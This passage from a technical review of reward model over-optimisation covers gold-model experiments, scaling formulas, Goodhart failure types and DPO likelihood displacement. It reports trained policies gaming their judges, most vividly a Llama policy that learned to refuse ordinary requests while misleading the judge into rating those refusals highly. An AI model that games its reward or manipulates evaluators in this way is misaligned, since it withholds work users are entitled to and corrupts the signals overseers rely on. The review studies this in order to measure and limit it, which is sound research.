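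Training on slightly stale responses can save time. In Ivison and colleagues' standard set-up, PPO generated 64 responses before each update. Generating 512 and then making eight updates cut training time from 60 hours to 12 and lowered the average score from 61.7 to 61.1. That 0.6-point loss is about as large as the difference between two runs of the standard set-up, which scored 62.2 in their main comparison. Reusing each response for several updates is riskier. In Tajwar and colleagues' shortest-response task, PPO could make eight updates on each response without doing worse, but Ivison and colleagues found that repeated passes over a batch made training unstable.

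PPO also takes more engineering work. Developers have to tune its settings, control response length and check that the policy isn't exploiting the reward model. Ivison and colleagues' PPO runs sometimes collapsed entirely after more than one pass through the prompts, while their DPO recipe used three passes through the data. For a team with a fixed budget, their results favour finding better preference data before switching from DPO to PPO.

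## Over-optimisation measured with a simulated judge

Collecting human judgements at every stage of many training runs to measure over-optimisation would be very expensive, so researchers often use a fixed model, called the gold model, in place of people. In most of these experiments, the gold model's score rises and then falls as optimisation continues, whether or not training uses a separate reward model. Experiments of this kind have also shown that the judge that best predicts the gold model's choices on stored responses is not always the best one to train with.

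### A gold model in place of human raters

Gao and colleagues used InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the gold model. A policy generated pairs of responses to the same prompts, and they labelled the response that the gold model scored higher as the preferred one. They held back a tenth of the resulting 100,000 pairs for testing. They trained proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest, as a developer would train a reward model on human labels.

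The researchers then optimised the policy, which had 1.2 billion parameters in most experiments, against a proxy without using the gold scores. Because the gold model could score far more responses than human raters could read, they could track both rewards throughout a PPO run and test best-of-n sampling with up to 60,000 responses per prompt. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero and scaled the gold scores to a standard deviation of 1.

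The gold model's preferences are always consistent, so inconsistent raters cannot explain a fall in the gold reward. The fall must come from the proxy's imperfect copy of those preferences.

### The curves and their peaks

As optimisation increased, the proxy reward kept rising while the gold reward peaked and then fell. Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas fit the gold reward well if distance from the starting policy is measured by d, the square root of the KL divergence:

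best-of-n: gold reward = d(a − b d)

reinforcement learning: gold reward = d(a − b log d)

Some later surveys misstate the second formula. In both formulas, a describes the early gains and b the losses that build up with distance. The researchers fitted a and b separately for each method, so b for best-of-n cannot be compared with b for reinforcement learning.

The gold reward peaks where its slope is zero. For best-of-n the slope is a − 2bd, so the peak is at d = a/(2b), where the KL divergence is a²/(4b²) and the gold reward is a²/(4b). A figure caption in the paper gives a/(2b) as the maximum score, but it is the distance at which the maximum occurs. The table uses illustrative values of a = 0.8 and b = 0.2, which put the peak at d = 2, a KL divergence of 4 nats.

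| Responses sampled (n) | KL divergence (nats) | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.64 | 0.51 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 0.72 |
| about 150 | 4.0 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 0.76 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0.53 |

With these values, an experiment that stopped at n = 1,000 would barely show the decline. Gao and colleagues chose their best-of-n formula using results up to n = 1,000, before running the experiment with 60,000 responses. The formula predicted the new results well, which is stronger evidence for it than a good fit to data they had already seen.

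For reinforcement learning the slope is a − b − b log d, so the gold reward peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1), where it equals b × d. With a = 0.8 and b = 0.32, the peak is at d = 4.5, a KL divergence of about 20 nats, and the gold reward there is 1.43. The decline is more gradual than for best-of-n, which loses all its gains at 4 times the KL divergence of its peak, while reinforcement learning loses them at about 7.4 times. The formula cannot hold for very small changes to the policy, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

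Both improving the policy and over-optimising it took far more KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. Some changes to a policy increase the KL divergence without affecting either reward, so the same KL divergence can mean different amounts of optimisation under different methods. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy reward instead of KL divergence, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak gold reward.

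### What moves the peak

Larger proxy reward models gave higher gold rewards and less over-optimisation. For reinforcement learning, a could be held constant across all sizes, so larger models differed only in having a smaller b. The position of the reinforcement learning peak depends exponentially on a/b, so a modest reduction in b can move it far. In the example above, reducing b by a fifth would move the peak from 20 nats to about 70. The same reduction would move the best-of-n peak only from 4 nats to 6.25.

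More preference data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than chance. Four passes through 2,000 comparisons did not improve gold reward over one pass, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons did much better, so the models needed more distinct examples rather than more training steps. Gao and colleagues expected the threshold to be lower for larger reward models, but it was not. Other results inside OpenAI conflicted with this finding, so it may be specific to the set-up.

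The earlier study found no simple formula for the effect of data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) repeated the design with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, proxies of up to 4 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. Peak gold reward grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so each further gain required many times more data.

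Policy size made less difference. A 6-billion-parameter policy started with a higher gold reward than the 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less from optimisation, but both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same, although a more capable policy might be expected to find the proxy's errors sooner. The experiment tested only two policy sizes, so it could easily have missed a weak trend.

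The KL penalty did not improve the results either. At a given KL divergence, it raised the proxy reward but not the gold reward. The penalty only made a run settle at an earlier point on the same curve, much like stopping training sooner. A developer would still have to know where the peak was, and could not tell from the proxy reward. Gao and colleagues warn that this result could be particularly sensitive to the training settings, and they switched the penalty off in all their other experiments.

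### The same hump without a reward model

Direct training methods such as DPO can over-optimise too. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC with seven values of β each. SLiC replaces DPO's curved loss with a straight line, 1 minus the margin between the two implicit rewards, which stays at zero once the margin reaches 1. The worked pair from the DPO section had a margin of 0.4, so its SLiC loss would be 0.6.

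GPT-4 Turbo compared each model's summaries of 256 posts with those in the dataset. For all three losses, the win rate rose with KL divergence and then fell. Runs with a loose constraint often did best a quarter of the way through one pass over the data, then got worse while their KL divergence kept growing. With 256 posts, each win rate has a margin of error of about six percentage points, but the same rise and fall appeared across losses and model sizes. A smaller test with the 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 on Anthropic's HH-RLHF data showed a similar pattern.

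The decline was worst for the smallest model, which moved furthest from its starting point and began to get worse almost immediately. IPO generally kept the KL divergence lower than DPO and SLiC did, and with the largest model it showed little or no over-optimisation. Policy size may matter more here than in Gao and colleagues' experiments because a directly trained policy is also its own reward model.

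The reinforcement learning formula fitted these win rates well, with about half the error of a quadratic curve in KL divergence. A quadratic curve in d, the shape of the best-of-n formula, fitted about equally well. The data therefore support a rise and then a fall in win rate, but they are not enough to tell which formula is right.

To find out what the models had learned, Rafailov and colleagues tested how well a response's length predicted its implicit reward. For responses the trained model had written to new prompts, they fitted

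log(π(y) / π_ref(y)) = γ × length(y) + error

and recorded R², the share of the variation in the log ratio that length explains. Length explained much more of it for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the larger two, and more at every size when the KL constraint was tight. The researchers suggest that a model with little capacity, or little room to move, relies on the simplest features of the preference data. Length cannot be the whole problem, though, because a version of DPO with a correction for length over-optimised as well.

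The implicit reward's accuracy at ranking held-out pairs barely predicted over-optimisation. It had little or no relation to the win rate for DPO and SLiC. For IPO the two were weakly related, but only because larger models did better on both.

Rafailov and colleagues trace the problem to DPO's loss, which, as the three-response example showed, does not determine the probability of a response missing from the data. They used a single preference pair to train a small network that chooses sequences of actions. Under all three losses, a substantial share of the probability moved to sequences outside the pair.

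### Accurate judges that train worse policies

More recent experiments use generative judges, which are language models that read two responses and write a verdict. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) used a creative writing task to compare judges that write out their reasoning before deciding with judges that give only a verdict. The gold model was a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, with readers' votes determining the better story in each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs.

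The gold model then labelled more story pairs, which the researchers used to train judges with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. At every size, the reasoning judges predicted the gold model's choices on stored pairs more accurately than the answer-only judges. Each judge then supplied the labels for online DPO, and the gold model compared the resulting policies' stories. The researchers used those comparisons to calculate Elo ratings, in which a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the time.

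Answer-only judges trained the better policy in seven of the eight settings.

| Policy size | Judge size | Answer-only judge's lead in peak Elo | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | 4B | −35 | −134 to 49 |
| 1.7B | 4B | 113 | 43 to 176 |
| 4B | 0.6B | 41 | −32 to 104 |
| 4B | 1.7B | 145 | 104 to 239 |
| 4B | 4B | 135 | 49 to 241 |
| 4B | 8B | 41 | −67 to 143 |
| 4B | 14B | 269 | 128 to 488 |
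| 8B | 4B | 302 | 158 to 573 |

The lead averages 126 points, equivalent to winning about 67% of comparisons. Only five of the eight intervals exclude zero. The intervals cover only chance variation in the comparisons, and each combination had only one training run, so a repeat could give different leads.

One run shows over-optimisation clearly. A 4-billion-parameter policy trained with a reasoning judge of the same size reached a gold rating of 803 at step 320 and fell to 501 by step 460. Over the same steps, its rating from the training judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972. By the Elo formula, the gold model would rate the earlier version's story higher about 85% of the time, while the training judge would rate the later version's higher about 72% of the time. The size of the fall is uncertain because the gold rating dropped by 76 points in the last ten steps.

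Training a judge for longer could also make it more accurate but less useful. A reasoning judge saved after 250 training steps was 79.2% accurate and trained a better policy than the version saved after 300 steps, which was 82.3% accurate. Larger judges generally helped, even when they were larger than the policy. With answer-only judges, a 4-billion-parameter policy's score peaked at 1,488 with a judge of the same size and at 1,719 with a 14-billion-parameter judge.

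Some runs ended before over-optimisation began. When Raychev and colleagues lowered β from 0.1 to 0.002 in shorter runs with an answer-only judge, the peak gold rating rose from under 400 to 1,122. If training stops early enough, a strict constraint can therefore hold the gold rating down more than it protects it from over-optimisation.

The experiment does not show that reasoning makes a judge worse to train with. The answer-only judges learned by imitating the gold model's verdicts, while the reasoning judges learned by reinforcement learning, so the difference could come from how they were trained. The gold model is also an answer-only judge and may share biases with the other answer-only judges.

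*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found nearly the opposite with a reasoning model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, as the gold judge. The policies were trained with GRPO, and every policy trained with an answer-only judge over-optimised severely. Larger judges raised the peak gold score and delayed its decline, but neither larger judges nor a KL penalty prevented the decline. Policies trained with reasoning judges earned very high gold scores.

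The reasoning judges succeeded only after learning to imitate the gold model's written reasoning. Those trained by reinforcement learning alone, like the ones in Raychev and colleagues' study, produced policies that over-optimised. The two types of 4-billion-parameter judge predicted the gold model's scores almost equally well, with agreement of 85.9 and 85.1 on a scale where 100 is perfect. An answer-only judge with 14 billion parameters, which received scoring guidelines written by the gold model, agreed more closely, at 89.7, but its policies also over-optimised. In both studies, the judges that worked best were the ones whose way of reaching a verdict was most like the gold model's. This similarity may explain both results, but neither study tested it.

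### How well accuracy predicts the result of training

Developers usually choose a reward model by its accuracy, the share of stored preference pairs that it ranks correctly. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well accuracy predicts the results of optimising a policy against the model. They trained ten reward models on the same data, reversing a different share of the labels for each, and used each in turn as the gold model with the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they calculated the policy's improvement in gold reward from optimising the proxy as a fraction of the improvement from optimising the gold reward directly.

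The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO, where 1 means identical rankings. Accuracy is therefore informative, but reward models with similar accuracy could still produce quite different policies. The correlation rose when Wen and colleagues tested the reward models on more responses to each prompt.

A reward model's accuracy can mislead because it depends on which pairs are in the test. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) points out that a reward model in training scores only the current policy's responses to the training prompts, which may look very different from a benchmark's. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026), accuracy on the training prompts predicted which reward model would train the best policy much better than accuracy on the public benchmark RewardBench 2 did. The benchmark's own paper, *RewardBench 2*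 (2025), lists eight strong reward models with accuracies from 55.5% to 68.5%. The policies trained on them with PPO scored between 59.5 and 60.7, and the least accurate reward model produced the highest-scoring policy. Differences that small may be mostly chance, which would mean that the 13-point range in accuracy had no visible effect on the policies.

Two judges that each mislabel 20% of pairs can have very different effects on the policy, depending on which pairs they mislabel. A wrong label pushes the policy in the wrong direction, and it does more harm when the policy responds strongly to that pair.

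A judge's scores must also distinguish between responses. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, trained small policies on medical and scientific questions with GRPO, using a judge that checked each response against a list of criteria. The judge either marked each criterion true or false or rated it from 0 to 10. With the 20-billion-parameter judge, the ratings were less accurate than the true-or-false marks in all four settings, but policies trained on the ratings did better in seven of eight comparisons. Most of the differences between policies were small. The ratings produced fewer ties, so GRPO could learn from more groups of responses.

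A larger judge does not always produce a higher-scoring policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a policy trained with a judge built on a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored higher than one trained with an 8-billion-parameter generative judge.

There is also evidence in favour of accuracy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) compared several measures of reward models with how much people liked the chatbots trained on them. Accuracy on human preference pairs was the best predictor, ahead of accuracy at recognising correct answers. A reward model's performance in its weakest areas was also more informative than its average performance, which would make sense if policies exploit those weaknesses. This result carries extra weight because people, rather than a gold model, judged the chatbots.

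### When the gold model is wrong

The gold model is also a learned proxy for human judgement, and it makes errors. In a small example from Gao and colleagues, the prompt is the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The smallest n at which the proxy selected the right answer was 10, and the gold model gave that response, "A sponge", a score of 0.48. At n = 30,000, the proxy selected a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which the gold model scored higher, at 0.55.

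A curve of gold reward measures only the gap between the proxy and the gold model. It doesn't measure the gap between the gold model and what people want, which Gao and colleagues name as the main limitation of their work. Human raters can choose responses that only appear to be good, and a gold model trained on their choices may score such responses highly. The proxy and gold models may also share errors, particularly when they come from the same family, as they did in the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Raychev and colleagues. A policy could exploit a shared error without lowering the gold reward.

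Liu and colleagues found something similar when they read the responses of their highest-scoring policy, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests and mislead the judge into rating the refusals highly. The gold score rose fastest late in training, after the policy had apparently learned this strategy, even though the responses were becoming useless. Rewriting the gold model's instructions did not solve the problem. The strategy also worked on a different judge, GPT-4.1, which preferred the policy's responses to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a newer version of Arena-Hard. In 2022, Gao and colleagues had considered their own models too weak to manipulate a judge and warned that their curves might not hold for models that could.

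Raychev and colleagues' gold ratings have a milder version of this weakness. When the policy and judge both had 4 billion parameters, 94% of the stories from the answer-only policy's best checkpoint began with the same line. The gold model compares only two stories at a time, so it cannot penalise such repetition. The researchers also used a larger Qwen3 model to compare 80 pairs of stories from policies trained with the two kinds of judge. It chose the answer-only policy's story in 42 pairs, which is too close to half to confirm the gold model's ranking.

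In the experiments with DPO, IPO and SLiC, people labelled the training pairs but GPT-4 Turbo judged the results, so part of the decline could reflect disagreement between GPT-4 Turbo and the labellers.

Anthropic's design used human labels throughout. According to Lambert, the researchers split their human preference data in half and trained a 52-billion-parameter reward model on each half. They then optimised a policy against one reward model and scored it with both. A growing gap between the two scores reveals errors specific to the reward model used for optimisation. It cannot reveal a bias that the raters had, because both halves of the data would contain it.

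## Mathematical results on why proxy rewards fail

In experiments with a gold model, the gold reward usually rises and then falls, but the curves alone do not show why it falls. Ordinary random error in the proxy is not enough to cause the fall. Several theorems give sufficient conditions for the fall, but each depends on assumptions that real training may not meet.

### Noise alone does not reverse the gains

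Suppose the proxy reward equals the true reward plus random noise that averages zero. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for quality and partly for lucky noise. If the true reward and the noise are independent and normally distributed, Gao and colleagues show that a response with proxy score s has an expected true reward of

m + (s − m) × V_true / (V_true + V_noise)

where m is the average true reward and V_true and V_noise are the variances of the true reward and the noise. With equal variances, a response that scores 4 points above average is on average only 2 points better than average. Noisier proxies make the slope shallower, but it never becomes negative, so the true reward keeps rising with the proxy. A fall means that at least one of the assumptions about the noise is wrong.

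Gao and colleagues discuss four ways a proxy can fail, using a classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant.

| Type of Goodhart failure | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | High scores partly reflect noise | The reward model happens to overrate a mediocre summary |
| Extremal | The proxy matches quality on typical responses but not on extreme ones | Longer answers are better up to a point, but the policy keeps making them longer |
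| Causal | The proxy relies on a feature that accompanies quality without producing it | Informative answers tend to be long, so the policy pads its answers |
| Adversarial | The policy manipulates the proxy | The policy misleads a judge into rating refusals highly |

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" links regressional failure to a, the coefficient for early gains in its gold reward formulas, and suggests that extremal failure probably accounts for most of b, the coefficient for losses. This is an interpretation of the curves, as the paper reports no experiment that separates the two types. It implies that collecting fresh comparisons during training would reduce the extremal losses but not the regressional ones. If a and b stay constant, splitting a reinforcement learning run of total distance d into k rounds, with a new reward model for each, adds b × d × log k to the final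 gold reward.

### Errors that are occasionally enormous

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that if the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policies get arbitrarily high proxy reward while staying arbitrarily close to the reference policy.

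The proof raises the probability that a response's reward exceeds a threshold t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the average reward. The table uses c = 10 and compares a heavy tail, where the original probability of exceeding t is 1/t³, with a light tail, where it is e^(−t).

| Tail | Threshold t | Probability before | Probability after | KL divergence (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy | 1,000 | 10⁻⁹ | 1% | 0.15 |
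| Heavy | 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.001% | 0.0003 |
| Light | 1,000 | e^(−1,000) | 1% | 9.9 |
| Light | 1,000,000 | e^(−1,000,000) | 0.001% | 10.0 |

With the heavy tail, gaining the same 10 points of reward requires less and less KL divergence as the threshold rises, whereas with the light tail it still requires about 10 nats. If errors make the proxy heavy-tailed while the true reward is light-tailed, a policy can gain unlimited proxy reward with a tiny KL divergence. That divergence hardly changes the true reward, so the policy is no better than the reference policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

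The result depends on the heavy tail but does not require the errors to be independent of quality. It proves only that these policies exist, not that PPO would find one. Kwa and colleagues think training with a KL penalty is more likely to increase both the reward and the divergence, which could still improve the true reward. Putting an upper limit on the reward function rules out the problem, but can distort tasks whose true reward is heavy-tailed, such as trading shares.

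They also proved that if the errors are light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward has no upper bound, then the optimal policy's true reward grows without limit as the penalty β shrinks to zero.

To see which case applies in practice, they examined the scores of two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, and therefore light-tailed, although the larger model's scores for random text were ambiguous. They then searched for token sequences that the larger model scored unusually highly. A policy that responded 1% of the time with the highest-scoring sequence they found would diverge from the reference chatbot by 13.35 nats and gain less than 0.03 points of reward. The search covered a tiny fraction of possible sequences, so it does not rule out a heavy tail.

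If reward models do have light-tailed errors, the fall in Gao and colleagues' gold reward needs another explanation. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the errors depend on quality. In their example, the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The proxy equals the true reward for responses whose true reward is below −1 or above 1, but adds normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2 to the responses in between. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every level of quality.

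In this example, the average true reward is about 0.74 for responses with a proxy score of at least 1, but only about 0.32 for those with a score of at least 4, because nearly all of the latter are ordinary responses whose errors happened to raise their scores. At still higher scores, the average slowly climbs towards a limit of 1, although the paper gives the limit as 0. If the errors were independent, the average would grow without limit. Errors concentrated on one kind of response are therefore enough to make the true reward fall, even without a heavy tail.

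### Almost every proxy is hackable

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) looked for proxies that are safe however a policy is optimised, without considering how errors are distributed. They call a proxy hackable if changing the policy can raise the average proxy reward while lowering the average true reward.

A proxy can rank every response correctly and still be hackable. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 0, 1 and 2 and proxy rewards of 0, 1 and 3. A policy that always gives B has a true reward and a proxy reward of 1. A policy that gives A 60% of the time and C 40% of the time has a higher average proxy reward, 1.2, but a lower average true reward, 0.8.

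Skalse and colleagues proved that when policies can choose actions with any probabilities, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks all policies exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is the same for every policy. This is because average reward is a weighted sum, so unless the two rewards weight behaviour in the same way, some small change in the probabilities raises one and lowers the other. The same result holds for only the policies that score close to the best on the proxy, or only the nearly deterministic ones.

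The conclusion depends on having a continuous range of policies. For any finite set of policies that differ in behaviour, useful unhackable proxies exist. For example, suppose a robot can clean or skip each of three rooms, and cleaning each room is equally valuable. A proxy that rewards cleaning only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, but one that rewards cleaning only the attic is hackable because it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms.

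Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is arguably too strict. Hacking may not occur even with a hackable proxy, since training may never make the harmful change. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proposes a definition based on comparison with a base policy. The proxy must correlate with the true reward on that policy's behaviour, and it is hackable if the policy that maximises it earns less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes this definition as less strict. The definition also excludes milder over-optimisation. If the true reward rises by 1 point and then falls by half a point, the final policy is still better than the base policy, so the proxy does not count as hackable.

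### How much a set of comparisons can achieve

Neither of these definitions takes account of how much preference data a developer has. Aouad and colleagues derived a limit on the gain in true reward from M comparisons and a KL budget of K nats. In their model, every possible response has an independent, normally distributed true reward with standard deviation s, and each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They proved that

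gain ≤ s × √( 2 × min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

The KL budget supplies one half of the bound. For any positive number t, a standard inequality about KL divergence gives

gain ≤ K/t + t s²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/s, where it equals s√(2K).

The other half comes from the data. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses and give no information about the rest, whose expected reward stays at the average. A policy can therefore raise its expected reward only by choosing well among the compared responses. At most about 2pM of these are relevant to a typical prompt. The second limit follows because the best of N independent normal draws exceeds the mean by at most s√(2 log N) on average. The extra 1 in the formula allows for prompts with no relevant compared response.

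If p is 1%, the data limit the gain to about 2.5 standard deviations with 1,000 comparisons and about 4.5 with a million. These limits correspond to KL budgets of about 3 and 10 nats. Aouad and colleagues also constructed datasets and proxies whose gains come within a constant factor of the bound, even with noisy labels, so a tighter proof could not change the square-root-of-logarithm growth.

This result explains why gains level off, but not why they reverse. In the construction, the proxy is the expected true reward given the comparisons, and optimising it cannot lower the average true reward.

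Aouad and colleagues used their experiment with a 70-billion-parameter gold model, described earlier, to test how the gain depends on M. They measured the peak gold reward on 128 new prompts, with 8,192 stored responses to each. They fitted four curves to the peaks for the smallest proxy, which has 0.6 billion parameters.

| Peak gold reward grows with | R² |
|---|---|
| √(log M) | 0.992 |
| log M | 0.990 |
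| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The data clearly favour some form of logarithmic growth, but √(log M) and log M fit almost equally well because the two curves have almost the same shape over this range. With noisy labels, log M fitted the smallest proxy slightly better (0.954 against 0.951). With noiseless labels, √(log M) had a small but statistically significant advantage for the proxies with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

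The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of the stored responses that imitates the optimal KL-penalised policy. They did not train a policy, so the result may not carry over to PPO. The data half of the bound also assumes that comparisons give no information about other responses. But the experiment used new test prompts, so the proxies could succeed only by generalising to responses that nobody had compared. The good fit is therefore stronger evidence for the formula than for the model behind it.

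### Responses missing from the data

Poor data coverage can cause errors with a reward model as well as with DPO, because the reward model will greatly overestimate the reward for some responses unlike any in the data.

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied rewards that are a weighted sum of known features. As comparisons accumulate, the best-fitting weights converge to the true ones, but only along directions in which the compared responses differ. Zhu and colleagues constructed cases where a policy that always picks the highest-scoring response under the fitted weights loses at least 0.1 points of reward on average, however many comparisons there are.

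More data does not always help. Suppose responses A, B and C have true rewards of 2, 1 and 0, and the dataset compares A with B thousands of times but B with C only once. By the Bradley–Terry formula, C wins that single comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the best-fitting reward for C is as high as the model allows, so the policy picks C and loses 2 points of true reward compared with picking A. The average loss is 0.54 points, and further comparisons of A and B would not reduce it.

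Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026) point out in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* that RLHF and DPO both treat the estimated reward as if it were exact. When two responses have almost equal estimates but one is much less certain, the more certain one is the safer choice, yet both methods favour whichever estimate is higher. Pessimistic algorithms, which mark down uncertain rewards, have better guarantees, though these still require the data to cover a good policy's responses.

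DPO needs much broader coverage than PPO to guarantee a good result. Song, Swamy and colleagues (2024) proved in *The Importance of Online Data* that DPO needs global coverage, which means that, for some constant C, no policy makes any response more than C times as likely as the reference policy does. For each response, there is a policy that always gives it, so the reference policy must give every response a probability of at least 1/C. There are more than 10^225 possible responses of 48 tokens, so C would have to exceed 10^225, which makes the guarantee worthless in practice.

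PPO needs this condition to hold only for policies within a limited KL divergence of the reference policy, because it computes its KL penalty on the policy's own samples. DPO has no such penalty, and Song and colleagues proved that the KL divergence between its policy and the reference policy can be infinite.

Even with a small KL divergence from the reference policy, a policy can give some responses far more often than the reference policy does. At about 5 nats, it can give one response 1% of the time although that response is around e^500 times less likely under the reference policy. Catastrophic Goodhart relies on the same weakness, since occasionally giving a very rare response adds little to the KL divergence. PPO's guarantee is therefore useful only if the reference policy also covers such responses reasonably well.

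Song and colleagues' analysis assumes that true rewards are bounded and that raters' preferences follow the Bradley–Terry model. It compares worst-case guarantees, so DPO can still do well on a particular dataset.

### When a DPO policy cannot express the true reward

DPO can fail even with good coverage if the policy has too few adjustable parameters to express the true reward. Gopalan and colleagues showed that DPO finds the implicit reward, among those its policy can express, whose predicted choices best match the true preference probabilities, with each pair of responses weighted by its number of comparisons. If the policy can express the true reward, these weights make no difference with unlimited data. Otherwise, they can determine which response the policy learns to favour.

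Their earlier example with one adjustable number θ, in which B is the best response, shows how much the weights can matter. Each response has a starting probability of one third, so coverage is excellent. With β = 1, DPO sets θ to 1 if the dataset compares only A with C, and the average reward falls from 2 to 1.85. If the dataset compares only A with B, DPO sets θ to −0.5, and the average reward rises from 2 to 2.20. Adding a few comparisons of the other pairs changes these results only slightly.

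The general analysis assumes a large β, which keeps the policy close to its starting point, but developers usually choose a small one. In this example, a small β causes a different problem. When β = 0.1 and the data contains only A–C comparisons, DPO sets θ to 10 and the policy almost always gives A. Its average reward is then about 2, no better than at the start. Reinforcement learning with an accurate reward model would move the policy towards B and raise the average reward to nearly 3.

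The example proves that limited capacity can cause this failure, not that it commonly does so in large models.

### When chosen responses become less likely

Because DPO's loss depends only on the margin, it can fall while the chosen response becomes less likely. Suppose training moves the log-probabilities in the worked pair from −40 to −43 for the chosen response and from −38 to −47 for the rejected one. The margin is then 0.1 × (−3 + 9) = 0.6, and the loss is 0.44, lower than the 0.51 in the original example. Yet the chosen response is about 20 times less likely than under the reference policy.

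Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. The probability that the chosen response loses has to go to other responses. The paper calls the displacement benign if those responses are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are much worse.

They produced the catastrophic kind by training on a single prompt with one-token answers. When they trained the one-billion-parameter model OLMo to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to 0.01, while versions of "Yes" became more likely. This setup rules out long responses and conflicts between training examples as explanations.

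Razin and colleagues base their explanation on the vectors that a language model uses to represent tokens. A DPO update shifts the model's internal state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector, which favours other tokens according to how well they align with that difference. For example, one coordinate might measure how affirmative a word is, with "Yes" at 1, "No" at −1 and "Never" at −2. If "No" is chosen over "Never", the difference is +1, an affirmative direction, so the update favours "Yes". The more the chosen and rejected tokens have in common, the more of the chosen token's direction cancels out.

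For longer responses, they derived a similarity score from the model's internal representations:

CHES = H(chosen) · H(rejected) − |H(chosen)|²

where H is the sum of the internal vectors at each step of a response. The derivation treats these vectors as if training could adjust each one freely, although in a real network they share parameters. It also assumes very small updates. Despite these simplifications, the score worked well on real data. When Razin and colleagues trained models on groups of 512 UltraFeedback pairs with different scores, groups with higher scores consistently showed larger falls in the chosen responses' log-probabilities. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other did not predict the fall.

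The main experiment used DPO to try to make two chatbots refuse more unsafe requests. Each model wrote two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled refusals as better than compliance. After training, the refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4% for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and from 80.5% to 54.8% for the 2-billion-parameter Gemma. Refusals fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

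In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals, and a general reward model had decided which was better. These pairs contained no compliant response to discourage, and lowering the probability of one refusal tended to lower that of others. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores raised refusal rates instead. Adding an imitation term to the loss also prevented the drop in refusal rates, but they rose less.

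However, some fall in likelihood is normal when a policy improves. Song and colleagues argue that if the data contain only mediocre responses, a good policy should make both responses in a pair less likely and move towards better ones. If raters compare only A and B in the earlier three-response example with β = 1, the optimal policy makes both less likely because C is better than either. This includes B, even though raters usually prefer it to A.

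This argument depends on the network generalising correctly from the comparisons of A and B to C, which is absent from the data. Otherwise, Song and colleagues note, DPO can raise the probability of poor responses instead. Razin and colleagues accept that displacement may often be harmless in general chat training, where DPO usually improves benchmark results. The DPO loss can be the same whether displacement is harmless or harmful, so developers have to sample from the trained policy to find out which responses became more likely.

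## Tested ways to limit over-optimisation

Developers can try to limit over-optimisation by limiting how much the policy changes, relying less on the reward, or improving the reward. Several remedies have helped in some experiments, but in others, some of those remedies gave worse results than training without them.

Except for a few mathematics tests, all the experiments below used AI models to judge the trained policies, either a gold model or a general judge such as GPT-4. The gains may therefore not carry over to human judges. Two of the 2026 studies also used the gold model to choose each method's settings, which a developer without a gold model cannot do.

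### Early stopping and KL control

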